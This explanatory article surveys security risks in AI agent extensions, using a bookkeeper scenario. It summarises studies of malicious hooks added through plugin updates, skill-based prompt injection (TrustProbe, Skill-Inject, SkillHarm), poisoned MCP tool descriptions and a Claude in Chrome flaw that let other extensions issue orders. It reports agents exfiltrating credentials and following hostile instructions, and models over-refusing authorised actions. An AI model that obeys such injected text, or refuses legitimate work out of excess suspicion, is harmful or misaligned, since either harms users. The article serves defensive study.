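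If the bookkeeper deletes the invoice skill's folder by hand, anything the skill had the agent write elsewhere stays. Many agents read files of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session, and some keep a memory of earlier work. A skill that can write to the disk can add to these files. Suppose it added a sentence about where to send copies of invoices. The agent would still read that sentence every morning after the skill was gone, and would have no way to tell it from the bookkeeper's own instructions, because the file doesn't record where each instruction came from (its provenance). Li and colleagues give this as one reason why removing a malicious skill is not enough.

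Configuration files carry a similar risk, and they take effect without the model's involvement. A change to one can add a hook that runs each time the agent starts, approve dangerous actions in advance or redirect the agent's traffic. Li and colleagues cite two flaws that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. In one, a malicious project could add hooks that ran commands before the user was asked whether to trust the project. In the other, a project's settings could send all the agent's traffic, including its access tokens, to an outsider's server. Both attacks began with a project that the user opened, but a skill that can edit the same files could leave similar changes behind.

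Criminals have already used this method. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads itself through software packages, added start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings. Uninstalling the infected package did not remove the hooks, because the settings file is not part of the package.

Harnesses can make such changes harder. Since version 2.1.160, Claude Code has prompted the user for approval before writing to files that can run code later, such as shell startup scripts (Anthropic, 2026). It does this even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions. The prompt covers only Claude Code's own writes, so a script the agent has already started can still write to the same files without approval unless a sandbox confines it.

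Stolen keys are the hardest to deal with because whoever has a copy no longer needs the agent. An access token for the bookkeeper's mailbox works from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it with the mail provider, even if the skill has been deleted. The malicious skills that Li and colleagues survey sought passwords saved in browsers, keys for logging in to other machines and tokens for cloud services.

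The bookkeeper also may not be able to find out which keys the skill took. Li and colleagues note that a script that reads keys from environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, leaves no trace of opening a file. They also cite a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga, in which a skill copied an entire software project to an outsider in four exchanges with the user while the audit log remained empty. Without a reliable record, it is safest to assume that the skill used everything in A. The bookkeeper would have to check the standing instructions, the settings and the start-up files, then replace every password and token the agent could reach, including those for accounts unrelated to invoices. None of this would bring back letters or bank details that had already left the computer.

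## Extension code that runs with the user's rights

An extension can misuse the bookkeeper's permissions through its text or, like Hardy's Trojan horse, directly through its code. Suppose the invoice skill's script copied the bookkeeper's saved passwords while it added up the totals. The model would follow the skill correctly, run the script and receive the right figures. This attack would work even if nobody could mislead the model.

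Extension code takes four main forms, which differ in what starts them and in what the user has a chance to approve:

| Form | What starts the code | What it can reach | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin in the harness's process | The harness, when it loads its plugins | The harness's memory and all the user's files | The installation |
| Hook | The harness, whenever the chosen event occurs | The user's files, environment variables and details of the event | The installation, but not always hooks that an update adds |
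| Local MCP server | The harness, usually at the start of a session | The user's files, the keys in its settings and whatever the agent sends it | The set-up and, in many products, each tool call |
| Script bundled with a skill | The agent, by running a command | The user's files and environment variables | The command, if the harness asks |

For all four forms, a sandbox can narrow what the code can reach.

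### Plugins inside the harness

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's machine. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway maintains connections to services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal, receives messages, assigns them to sessions and controls who may connect. At startup, the gateway reads each plugin's manifest, decides which plugins to enable and loads the code of native plugins into its own process. The plugins can then register tools, network handlers, hooks and background services for the rest of the program to use.

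A native plugin runs in the same process as the gateway and shares its memory, so it can read the messages and tokens the gateway is using and interfere with the gateway's functions, including those that ask the user for approval. The developers do not dispute this. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a security advisory database, records a March clarification that a plugin's ability to run commands is part of the trust OpenClaw gives it.

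OpenClaw can check a plugin's settings from its manifest without running the plugin's code, but it may load a trusted plugin's code before activating it to list what the plugin offers. Packages in other formats that OpenClaw supports carry less risk because it mostly treats them as collections of skills and does not load their code into the gateway.

OpenClaw's optional sandbox does not confine plugins that run inside the gateway. OpenClaw's security guidance describes running the agent's tools in isolation while the gateway stays on the host. Users can instead run the whole gateway in a container, which protects the rest of the computer but leaves the gateway's messages and tokens in the same container as the plugin.

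OpenClaw's developers have also written a shared library, fs-safe, that keeps file operations inside a chosen folder. It would stop a carelessly written invoice plugin from overwriting a file elsewhere, but a hostile author could choose not to use it. In a 2026 post about its security plans, OpenClaw says the library "is not a sandbox", because a plugin that is allowed to run shell commands can still do whatever those commands allow.

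Claude Code runs most plugin components in separate processes, but it now also supports plugins that Anthropic calls mods, which contain JavaScript functions that run in Claude Code's own process. Mods can respond to events and draw in the interface. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which he checked against Anthropic's documentation in November, as soon as the user enables a plugin, it can also add programs to the shell's search path, start background processes and replace the main session's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.

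Claude Code's permission rules do not confine this code, because they govern the model's tool calls. If the bookkeeper adds a rule that forbids Claude Code to read the payroll folder, the harness blocks the model's attempt to open a payroll file. But a plugin's background process can open the file directly through the operating system, which allows it. Soldani treats permission rules and operating-system isolation as separate layers of control, and regards confusing them as the most common cause of losing control of an agent.

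Moving a plugin into a separate process would protect the harness's memory but not the files on disk. In May 2026 OpenClaw's guidance listed where it kept credentials on disk, including files with the user's WhatsApp login and model provider accounts, and warned that any process with disk access could read the agent's saved session transcripts. Hooks, local servers and scripts already run in separate processes, and they can read such files when they run under the same user account.

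### Hooks

The model may trigger a hook, for instance by calling a tool to read an invoice, but it may get no indication that the hook ran. The harness can also pass the hook information about the event, so a hook that runs before a tool call can check what the agent is about to do and, in some products, change or stop it. A hook that runs afterwards may be able to change the result before the model receives it.

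These powers have good uses. The bookkeeper's firm could install a hook that stops the agent from deleting invoices, or one that logs every message it sends. A harness that stopped hooks from intervening would also lose these protections. The harness therefore has to treat hooks according to who supplied them, since an attacker's hook and the firm's own use the same mechanism.

### Local servers and bundled scripts

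If the invoice copier were a local MCP server, the harness would usually start it at the beginning of each session and leave it running. The server could read the bookkeeper's files before the model had called any of its tools. It would also have any access token stored in its settings, such as one for the online spreadsheet.

Many harnesses ask the user before each call to a server's tools. For example, the harness might ask the bookkeeper to approve copying a certain invoice into the spreadsheet. If the bookkeeper agrees, the server can copy the invoice and also do something else. If the bookkeeper refuses, the harness does not send the call, but the server is still running. The prompt controls which calls the agent makes, and thus what information it sends the server, but not what the server does on its own.

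Unlike the other three forms, a script bundled with a skill usually doesn't run until the model decides to run it. The agent starts the script through its shell tool when it judges that the skill suits the task, so permission rules apply and the harness may ask the user for approval. The request normally shows the command and the script's name, but not the code. The model usually receives only the script's output, so the user and the model can both agree to run a file that neither has read.

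OpenClaw's approvals go slightly further. When the user approves a command, OpenClaw ties the approval to one particular script file where it can. If a command that runs a script needs approval and OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one such file, it refuses to run the command. According to OpenClaw, this does not cover everything a script might load while it runs. According to the May guidance, OpenClaw by default ran commands on the user's machine without asking, which was an intentional choice for a machine with a single trusted user.

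### The hook-update experiment

Most of the evidence on these routes concerns what software would allow, but *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested one of them across several products. In the attack, the user installs a harmless version of a plugin, and a later update under the same name adds a hook that the harness runs at the next matching event. The assumed attacker controls only the plugin's public description, version numbers and hook configuration, has no access to the victim's computer, and exploits no programming error.

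In a demonstration on Claude Code, an update added three hooks to an installed plugin. Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

The main experiment used 40 test cases covering ten kinds of objective, such as collecting credentials, altering source code and changing the harness's configuration to gain more permissions. The team ran each case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models, 1,000 runs in total, in temporary environments with artificial files and credentials. A run counted as a success only if a separate check confirmed every effect the case required, so starting the hook was not enough.

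The attack succeeded in 770 runs and partly succeeded in 34. The other 196 failed, though no harness explicitly blocked any of them. Results differed greatly between harnesses:

| Harness | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 111 of 120 | 92.5% |
| WorkBuddy | 109 of 120 | 90.8% |
| OpenCode | 145 of 160 | 90.6% |
| OpenClaw | 131 of 160 | 81.9% |
| OpenHarness | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |
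| Codex CLI | 104 of 160 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 84 of 160 | 52.5% |

Success also depended on the attack's objective. Averaged across the harnesses, the success rate was 93.5% for cases that changed the configuration to gain permissions, 85.0% for cases that collected credentials, and 41.7% for cases that needed a continuing connection to an outside server. Cases that tried to leave something behind for later sessions succeeded in every run on OpenCode and WorkBuddy, in 6.2% of runs on OpenClaw and Claude Code, and in none on Codex CLI. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to limits on network and file access and to isolation. If so, restricting what a process may do reduced the success of these attacks even though nobody had recognised the hook as hostile.

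The success rate varied little between models on Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, where the standard deviation was at most 2.5 percentage points. On the other harnesses it was as high as 9.6 points. A harness runs a hook once its triggering event occurs, whichever model is in use. But some models call tools more often than others, which can affect whether a hook that waits for a tool call runs.

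A smaller test compared code with text directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues took 50 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions, and used hooks to pass those instructions to the model, leaving the model to decide whether to act. These attacks succeeded 28 times, while hooks that acted on the same 50 targets themselves succeeded 46 times. The researchers attribute the difference to removing the model's decision, but in 12 of the 22 failures the hook meant to pass on the text never started, so the model's judgement can account for at most ten.

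That test used Claude Code, and hooks that acted by themselves succeeded 92% of the time. This is far above Claude Code's 52.5% in the main experiment, which used different cases and a different model. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an attack on an ordinary user would work, particularly since the experiments assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update, and the study did not measure how many people would do either. The study does show that all seven harnesses would run a hostile hook in at least some ordinary configurations.

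The team also tested three scanning tools on 40 malicious packages and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious packages. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, found 19 with five general rules, and a set of eight rules that the team wrote specifically for hooks found 20. Together, the tools found 21 and raised no false alarms, though the harmless packages were artificial and low-risk. The team did not test commercial scanners made for agent extensions or tools that watch a program as it runs, which may do better.

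A more direct remedy would be to ask the user for approval again when a plugin adds a hook. The study estimates that the attack's success rate would be zero if new hooks could not inherit the approval given to an earlier version of the plugin. This estimate comes from the design of the attack rather than from runs on a modified harness, and it assumes that users would refuse the hook.

### Two ways a hook can deceive

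In one case from the study, a plugin offered to check a project's security. Its manifest also registered a hook to run before tool calls, under a name that suggested a routine check, and the user saw no separate request to approve it. When the user asked for an audit, the hook searched the environment variables for passwords and access tokens and saved what it found to a temporary file, while the plugin returned an ordinary audit report. Nothing unusual reached the model, so reading the conversation afterwards would not have revealed the theft.

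In the other case, a hook changed the information the model received about the user's files, but not the files themselves. A user asked the agent to check source code for security problems, and the checking tool correctly found two: a way for outsiders to run code, and passwords written into the program. The hook ran after the tool and replaced its result with a report of no problems. Based on that report, the model reasonably concluded that the code was safe and told the user so.

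For the bookkeeper, the equivalent would be a hook that changed the supplier's bank account number after the agent had read an invoice. The invoice on disk would still be correct, and the agent would accurately copy the number it had received, so the bookkeeper could find the change only by comparing the payment details with the original. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep the original result and record what each hook changed, which would let an investigator trace the false number to the hook.

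### What developers mean by trusting an author

OpenClaw's developers do not regard most of this as a flaw. The security policy in the project's code repository classes plugins as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components on which the security of the whole system depends. Installing or enabling a plugin gives it the same trust as any other program on that machine. Reading files and running commands is expected plugin behaviour under the policy, so anyone reporting a vulnerability has to show that a plugin crossed a boundary the developers promise to enforce. Soldani takes a similar view of Claude Code, recommending that organisations govern its third-party plugins, skills and MCP servers like any other software they depend on.

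The policy suits some plugins well. A plugin that connects OpenClaw to a new messaging service has to handle the user's messages and login, so even a well-confined version would need sensitive access. Users who wrote a plugin, or a firm that reviewed its code and controls its updates, have reason to trust it. The policy also matches the software, because it does not guarantee a barrier between plugins and the gateway, which their shared process could not provide.

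The argument depends on someone having chosen to trust the extension's author. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a case in which no one had. Before version 2026.3.12, OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins it found inside a project folder, so a user who downloaded a stranger's project to look at it could run the stranger's plugin without installing it. The entry rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10.

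Trusting an author also does not establish that the code came from that author. OpenClaw lets users list the plugins that may load, but by its own account the list checks only a plugin's identifier, not where the code came from. The software warns users before they install a plugin from a new source outside OpenClaw's own catalogue and its marketplace, ClawHub, but updates reuse the source the user has already accepted. OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code on the user's machine during installation or updates, although operators can add their own. In the hook-update study, the plugin's behaviour changed while its name and source stayed the same, so it would have passed a check of either.

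OpenClaw's developers propose to make ClawHub the authority on plugins that come through it. Their 2026 post describes attaching scan and review results to each version of a plugin, so that a warning can apply to a new release but not to earlier ones. ClawHub can also block downloads of a version it has marked as malicious. Because updates can change a plugin, judging each version works better than judging the author once. But somebody has to recognise the harmful version, and users can still install plugins from elsewhere. The developers want to keep that freedom because the machine belongs to the user.

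Even a correct judgement about an author doesn't settle everything the policy uses it to decide. The bookkeeper may have good reason to trust the author of an invoice copier to add up invoices, but no reason to give that person access to the mailbox. If the copier is a native plugin, the bookkeeper can't use it without also granting that access.

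## Extension text that the agent follows as instructions

Suppose the invoice skill's instructions included sending each finished spreadsheet to an outside address. The agent would send it with its own mail tool, from the bookkeeper's account. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf of the skill's author, who needs no access to the bookkeeper's computer. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction, which depends on both the model and how the harness presents the text.

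### How a skill's text reaches the model

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses load a skill in three stages. First, at the start of a session, the harness puts the skill's name, description and location into the system prompt. For the invoice copier, the description might be one sentence about copying dates and totals into a spreadsheet. That sentence appears alongside the developer's own rules in every session, even those unrelated to invoices.

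In the second stage, the full body of SKILL.md enters the conversation when the model judges that the skill suits a request or the user asks for it by name. In the third stage, the agent opens supplementary files that the instructions mention, such as a guide to different suppliers' layouts. A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md does not see what these files contain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, read the source code of 11 open-source agents to see how each one introduces a skill to its model. Five of them, including OpenClaw, list the installed skills and direct the model to fetch the right one. OpenClaw puts its list under a heading that marks skills as mandatory, and its system prompt requires the model to check the list before replying and to follow any file that matches. Another five have a special activation step. When a user invokes a skill in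 Kimi Code CLI, for example, the harness labels the text as a loaded skill and adds an instruction to follow it. The last agent, DB-GPT, puts the skill's text in its own configuration before the user types anything.

The bookkeeper installed the invoice skill so that the agent would follow its steps, and a model that treated those steps only as information would be no use. The harness therefore presents a stranger's text as instructions, but it does the same for every line in the file, whoever wrote it.

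It also weakens the common defence of training models to ignore instructions in material that should contain only data, such as the text of an email. In *Skill-Inject*, a benchmark described below, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out that this defence does not suit a skill, which consists entirely of instructions. The model has to judge whether an instruction is harmful, and that often depends on facts the file doesn't contain.

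### TrustProbe

Wang and colleagues built a tool called TrustProbe to test whether text in a skill could steer an agent into sensitive operations. They considered a flow from the text to an operation acceptable if the harness had checked the text for that operation, the user had consented to that class of use, or the harness still had a record of where the text came from when it decided whether to allow the operation. They counted any other flow as a failure of trust.

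TrustProbe searched each agent's code for functions that start programs, open files, send network requests or do something else sensitive. It traced backwards from each one to the code that could call it, which gave 1,566 paths ending in 202 groups of functions. For each path, a language model wrote a plausible skill, and TrustProbe added a canary, which is a unique string. It then installed the skill in the ordinary way, started a new session and recorded which functions ran and with what inputs.

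A path passed the canary test if the sensitive function ran, its inputs contained the canary, and the record of calls matched the predicted path. Wang and colleagues then checked separately for a harmful effect, such as the contents of a protected test file appearing in the conversation or a request arriving at a server they controlled. They used harmless commands and invented secrets throughout.

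When a skill failed, TrustProbe could revise it and try again, for up to eight rounds or 15 minutes per group of functions. It chose which skill to work on next by a score:

F = σ + 10/(1 + d) − π

Here σ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the skill suits the part of the agent it targets, d is the number of function calls still separating the run from the sensitive function, and π counts how often TrustProbe has already chosen that skill and that path. A skill that was rated 7, stopped four calls short and had been chosen once would score 7 + 2 − 2 = 7. This scoring favours skills that nearly worked, but keeps TrustProbe from spending all its time on one of them.

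The agents reached 1,150 of the 1,566 paths. The canary arrived and the harmful effect followed on 104 of them. Of these vulnerabilities, 49 let the skill's author choose a command for the agent to run, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests to an address the author chose, and one ran the author's code directly. The first version of the skill was enough for 75 of the 104.

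The campaign ran the agents with permissive settings that let them act without asking, and all but DB-GPT ran without a sandbox. Each of the 104 vulnerabilities is also a path through code, and several paths can end in the same operation, so a large program has more of them to find. The fact that OpenClaw had 24 and Kimi Code CLI had 12 does not mean OpenClaw is twice as dangerous.

### The same text as an ordinary prompt

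To test how much the skill format mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the header with the name and description from each successful skill and sent the remaining text as an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities reappeared. The other attempts mostly failed because the agent took different steps or passed different values to its tools, not because the model became more suspicious and refused.

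| Agent | Vulnerabilities found through skills | Reproduced as an ordinary prompt | Remaining under strict approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 1 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Pochi | 13 | 9 | No approval setting |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
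| DB-GPT | 1 | 0 | No approval setting |
| Agent Zero | 1 | 1 | No approval setting |
| Total | 104 | 33 | 31 of 89 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of packaging. Every case had already worked as a skill, some after several revisions, while nobody had tuned the prompts. The researchers also did not rerun the skills alongside the prompts, and agents' behavior varies between runs. Even so, OpenClaw's fall from 24 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance, and its system prompt has the strongest instructions to follow skills of any agent tested.

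### What approval settings stopped

Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, let users require approval for risky actions. Wang and colleagues repeated those 89 attacks under the strictest approval settings that could run unattended, so no request for approval was granted. The settings blocked 40 of the attacks, 31 still worked, and the other 18 failed for reasons that could not be determined from the logs.

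In nine of these, the user's rule covered the action but the harness never checked it. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules forbidding certain tools but did not load them at startup. OpenClaw checked its approval settings on two of its routes for running commands, but not on the default local route.

In the other 22, the approval system worked as designed but did not cover the operation. Most came from OpenClaw, whose approvals governed commands but not its tools for reading and writing files. In Hermes Agent and Qwen Code, a file search started a separate program, outside the part of the harness that asks for approval. In OpenClaw, a skill could have the agent open a bookkeeper's payroll folder even if the bookkeeper had made OpenClaw ask before every command, and so might reasonably think the folder was safe.

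OpenClaw accounted for 22 of the 31 attacks that survived. Of the 65 attacks on the other seven agents, nine survived, and three of those agents stopped every attack against them. Approvals can therefore work well when they cover all the ways of doing the same thing. The disclosure cases also don't show a complete theft, because a file's contents could count as disclosed once they appeared in the conversation, and an outsider would still need a channel for sending them out.

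None of the 11 agents recorded whether the inputs to a tool call came from the user or from a skill. The agents that did take a skill's involvement into account relaxed their checks because of it. OpenClaw has an optional setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with a skill. Qwen Code reads a skill's list of permitted tools and approves those tools in advance, so a field that looks like a limit on the skill actually grants it permissions.

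### Real skills on the same paths

Wang and colleagues also installed 633 published skills, from the marketplaces SkillsMP and ClawHub and from official collections, on every agent that could run them. These skills had no canary, so they looked for distinctive file names, addresses and commands from each skill's text. They discarded any that appeared in more than three skills or that the agent produced without the skill installed.

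In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive function along one of the paths TrustProbe had identified. A legitimate deployment skill that has the agent run a command uses the same path as an attacker's command would, so the figure does not show that a quarter of the skills were malicious.

To show how little separates the two, the researchers altered private copies of 15 of these skills so that the agent contacted their server instead of the intended service or, in one case, ran a different set-up command. They added no new instructions, and ten of the copies differed from the original by at most two lines. All 15 worked, and in one case a full set of login credentials reached the researchers' server. They had picked skills that already contained suitable addresses, so the result doesn't show how often this would work on skills in general.

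### What a single model leaves open

Every agent in the TrustProbe study ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. Using the same model throughout makes it possible to compare harnesses, but the study does not show how many of the 104 attacks would work on a stronger model.

*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared that model with 13 others on 60 tasks in which a skill's code, permissions or version had changed for the worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the task without achieving the attacker's goal 45.0% of the time, against 96.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the gap reflects ability, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only 53.3% of the same tasks when nothing was wrong with the skills. On 89 other tasks, where the hostile text arrived in a tool's reply, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.0%.

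A more cautious model might have refused some of TrustProbe's skills, and a more capable one might have followed complicated skills more faithfully and completed more of the paths. Neither would have fixed Kimi Code CLI's unloaded rules or added approvals to OpenClaw's file tools, because those faults are in the harness.

### Skill-Inject

Schmotz and colleagues compared models directly, running each one in its maker's coding agent. *Skill-Inject* consists of 202 pairs, each combining a user's task with a skill that contains a hostile instruction. The pairs draw on 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning and payments. A separate model judged each run from the agent's output, its files and a log of its commands.

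In 76 pairings the instruction is obviously harmful, such as one to delete the user's files. The other 126 are contextual, because the instruction could be proper in one setting and harmful in another. For example, the agent should follow an instruction to back up each document to an outside server if the server belongs to the bookkeeper's firm, but not if it belongs to a stranger, who would then have the accounts.

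The researchers therefore tested the contextual cases in three ways: with no guidance, with a company policy that authorised the action, and with one that forbade it. The table shows how often each model carried out the added instruction. The published results cover 139 contextual and 82 obvious cases, slightly more than the benchmark's stated totals.

| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, forbidden | Obviously harmful |
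|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | Not reported |
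| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% |

The last two columns are the clearest measures of failure, because an agent with no policy might reasonably assume that a backup was wanted. Telling the models that the action was forbidden helped most of them, especially GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Flash still went ahead more than half the time. Haiku 4.5's low figures are partly due to its weaker capabilities, since it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks when it had no policy, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

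Opus 4.5 did badly in the authorised column, where a higher figure is better. In one case, it described the authorising policy as part of an attack. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that vouching for the action made the model more suspicious. The agent would have refused a firm that really wanted its documents backed up. Both errors occur because the model has to infer from text whether an action is authorised.

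Two further tests varied the location of the hostile content. Putting it in a bundled script instead of the instructions raised the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% in contextual cases, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description raised the rate from 46.8% to 64.5%, averaged over three models with no policy in force. A reviewer with little time should therefore still read the description, since the harness loads it first and in every session.

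### Tests on newer models

Schmotz and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and newer versions of several of the models have since come out. In June, *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 879 attacks built into 71 skills. When a skill contained the hostile content from the start, attacks succeeded in 27.4% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7, 52.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81.4% with GPT-5.5 and 86.3% with GPT-5.4. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the attacks differ and many of them use scripts.

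Ning and colleagues also found that many attacks failed because the agent never opened the altered file. Among runs in which it did, the attack success rate for Opus 4.7 rose from 27.4% to 41.3%. That model explicitly refused in 37.8% of runs, more than any other, but its caution reduced the share of users' tasks it completed from 61.4% with clean skills to 47.6% with altered ones. The GPT models refused less than 5% of the time.

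In a second kind of attack, the first use of the skill did no visible harm but changed the skill's own files, and the damage came when the agent used the skill again. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell from 25.3% to 2.1%, presumably because neither session looked alarming by itself. An agent that judges each action separately may miss such an attack.

Refusals were rarer still in an August study of two coding agents used at Transurban, a toll-road company. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini CLI and Qwen Code skills that disguised harmful commands as routine preparation. Over 5,629 runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code between 72% and 74%. These rates count every attempt, whether or not the command would have done any damage. An agent explicitly recognised a safety problem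 in only 1.99% of all runs.

Tests of prompt injection in general are much more encouraging. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests, injections in emails, web pages, files and tool replies succeeded against its GPT-5.6 models between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

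Good results of this kind may not carry over to skills, which a model has reason to follow even if it was trained to distrust web pages. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), models that had resisted all 140 handwritten injections in a web browser followed hostile skill files in a simulated coding environment, on average 66.8% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6. Those averages cover only a few of the 54 attack methods that the researchers wrote, so they are better evidence of a difference between the two settings than of how often a typical attack succeeds.

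GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% in SkillLifeBench, which suggests that current models can do better. But the benchmark's 60 tasks are variations on 12 templates, and the agents could look up information such as which versions were approved or which permissions had been revoked. The bookkeeper's agent would usually have no such record.

### Tool descriptions that steer other tools

MCP servers can also supply text that the agent follows as instructions. A server gives each of its tools a name, a prose description and a typed list of inputs. The harness passes these to the model so it knows what each tool does and when to use it. If several servers are connected, the model may see all their descriptions at once, and nothing prevents one tool's description from including instructions about other tools.

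In an April 2025 demonstration, the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted server for sending email and to a hostile server that offered an unrelated tool. The hostile tool's description included directions for using the email tool, and the agent followed them, sending messages to an address the attacker had chosen instead of the recipient the user had named. The agent did not need to call the hostile tool for the attack to work.

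Suppose the bookkeeper adds a currency converter as a second extension, and its description contains a sentence about how to address emails to suppliers. The converter has no access to the mailbox, and sandboxing it would not help, because it contributes only text. If the agent follows that sentence, the mail server receives a correctly formed request from the bookkeeper's own agent. MCP's typed inputs prevent malformed requests, but an attacker's address is as valid in the recipient field as a supplier's.

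Invariant Labs recommended that clients, the harnesses that connect to MCP servers, show users the full descriptions, detect when a description changes and control how servers can affect each other. Some clients have since tightened their approvals. In July 2025 Cursor, an AI code editor, began asking for approval again whenever an MCP server's configuration changed, after Check Point showed that Cursor applied earlier approvals to altered configurations. Visual Studio Code also asks users to confirm that they trust a server when they first start it or change its configuration.

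These prompts concern the entry that tells the harness which server to start or contact. The descriptions come from the server, which can change them in a later session without changing the entry. A client could store a fingerprint of each description and request approval again if it changed, which would protect the bookkeeper from a converter that became malicious after installation. It would not help if the sentence about suppliers' emails was in the description from the start and the bookkeeper approved the converter without reading that sentence.

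## Outside programs that give the agent orders

The bookkeeper's Chrome extension for one supplier's website could not open the webmail in the next tab because its manifest did not name that site. But if the browser also contains an AI agent that is allowed to open the webmail, and the agent takes requests from the extension, the extension can have the agent read or send mail without gaining any permission of its own.

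The invoice extension submits a request where the harness expects the user's requests, and the harness does not check who sent it. The user never installed the extension in the agent, so the harness loads none of its code and the model reads no skill or tool description from it. Gal Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape* (2026), calls this attack prompt forcing, in which the attacker controls the agent's input channel and writes as the user. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails helps little here, because the request appears to come from the user.

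### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension made by Anthropic, is an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on sites where the user is logged in. In April 2026 the browser security company LayerX found that another Chrome extension could give it orders, and published the details in May.

Claude in Chrome had access to the user's accounts, including mail and documents. It accepted messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website, because its manifest listed that site as a permitted sender. But Chrome lets extensions run scripts on websites, and Claude in Chrome could not tell such a script from the site's own code. Any extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore give the agent orders.

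The attacking extension had to run on claude.ai, so a user can reduce the risk by checking which extensions are allowed to read or change data on that site. LayerX says the extension needed no permissions, which is true only of Chrome's special functions.

In demonstrations, LayerX had Claude share a restricted Google Drive document with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository and send an email. It also had Claude email a summary of the user's last five emails to an outside address and delete the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the attacking extension could supply it. Claude refused some actions outright, such as sharing an organisation's files externally, but it judged what a button did partly from the text on the page, which the extension could change.

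LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions cannot click them. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" did not get these requests. LayerX also found a way to start a session that skipped the requests even for users who had chosen to be asked.

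### The forged click

Anthropic then changed Claude in Chrome to accept only nine fixed tasks from the website, instead of any text an outside caller wrote. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

Another security company, Manifold Security, reported on 21 May that an extension could still start any of the nine tasks by simulating a click on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude in Chrome did not check this. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" turned on, the task ran without a prompt. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the task list changed what a caller could request but did not restrict who could make the request.

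Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, because it was already tracking the underlying problem in an earlier report that "remains open pending a complete fix." It later marked its internal report as resolved. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80 on 7 July, and The Hacker News (2026) unpacked that version and confirmed that the check was still missing. There was no patch as of 14 July.

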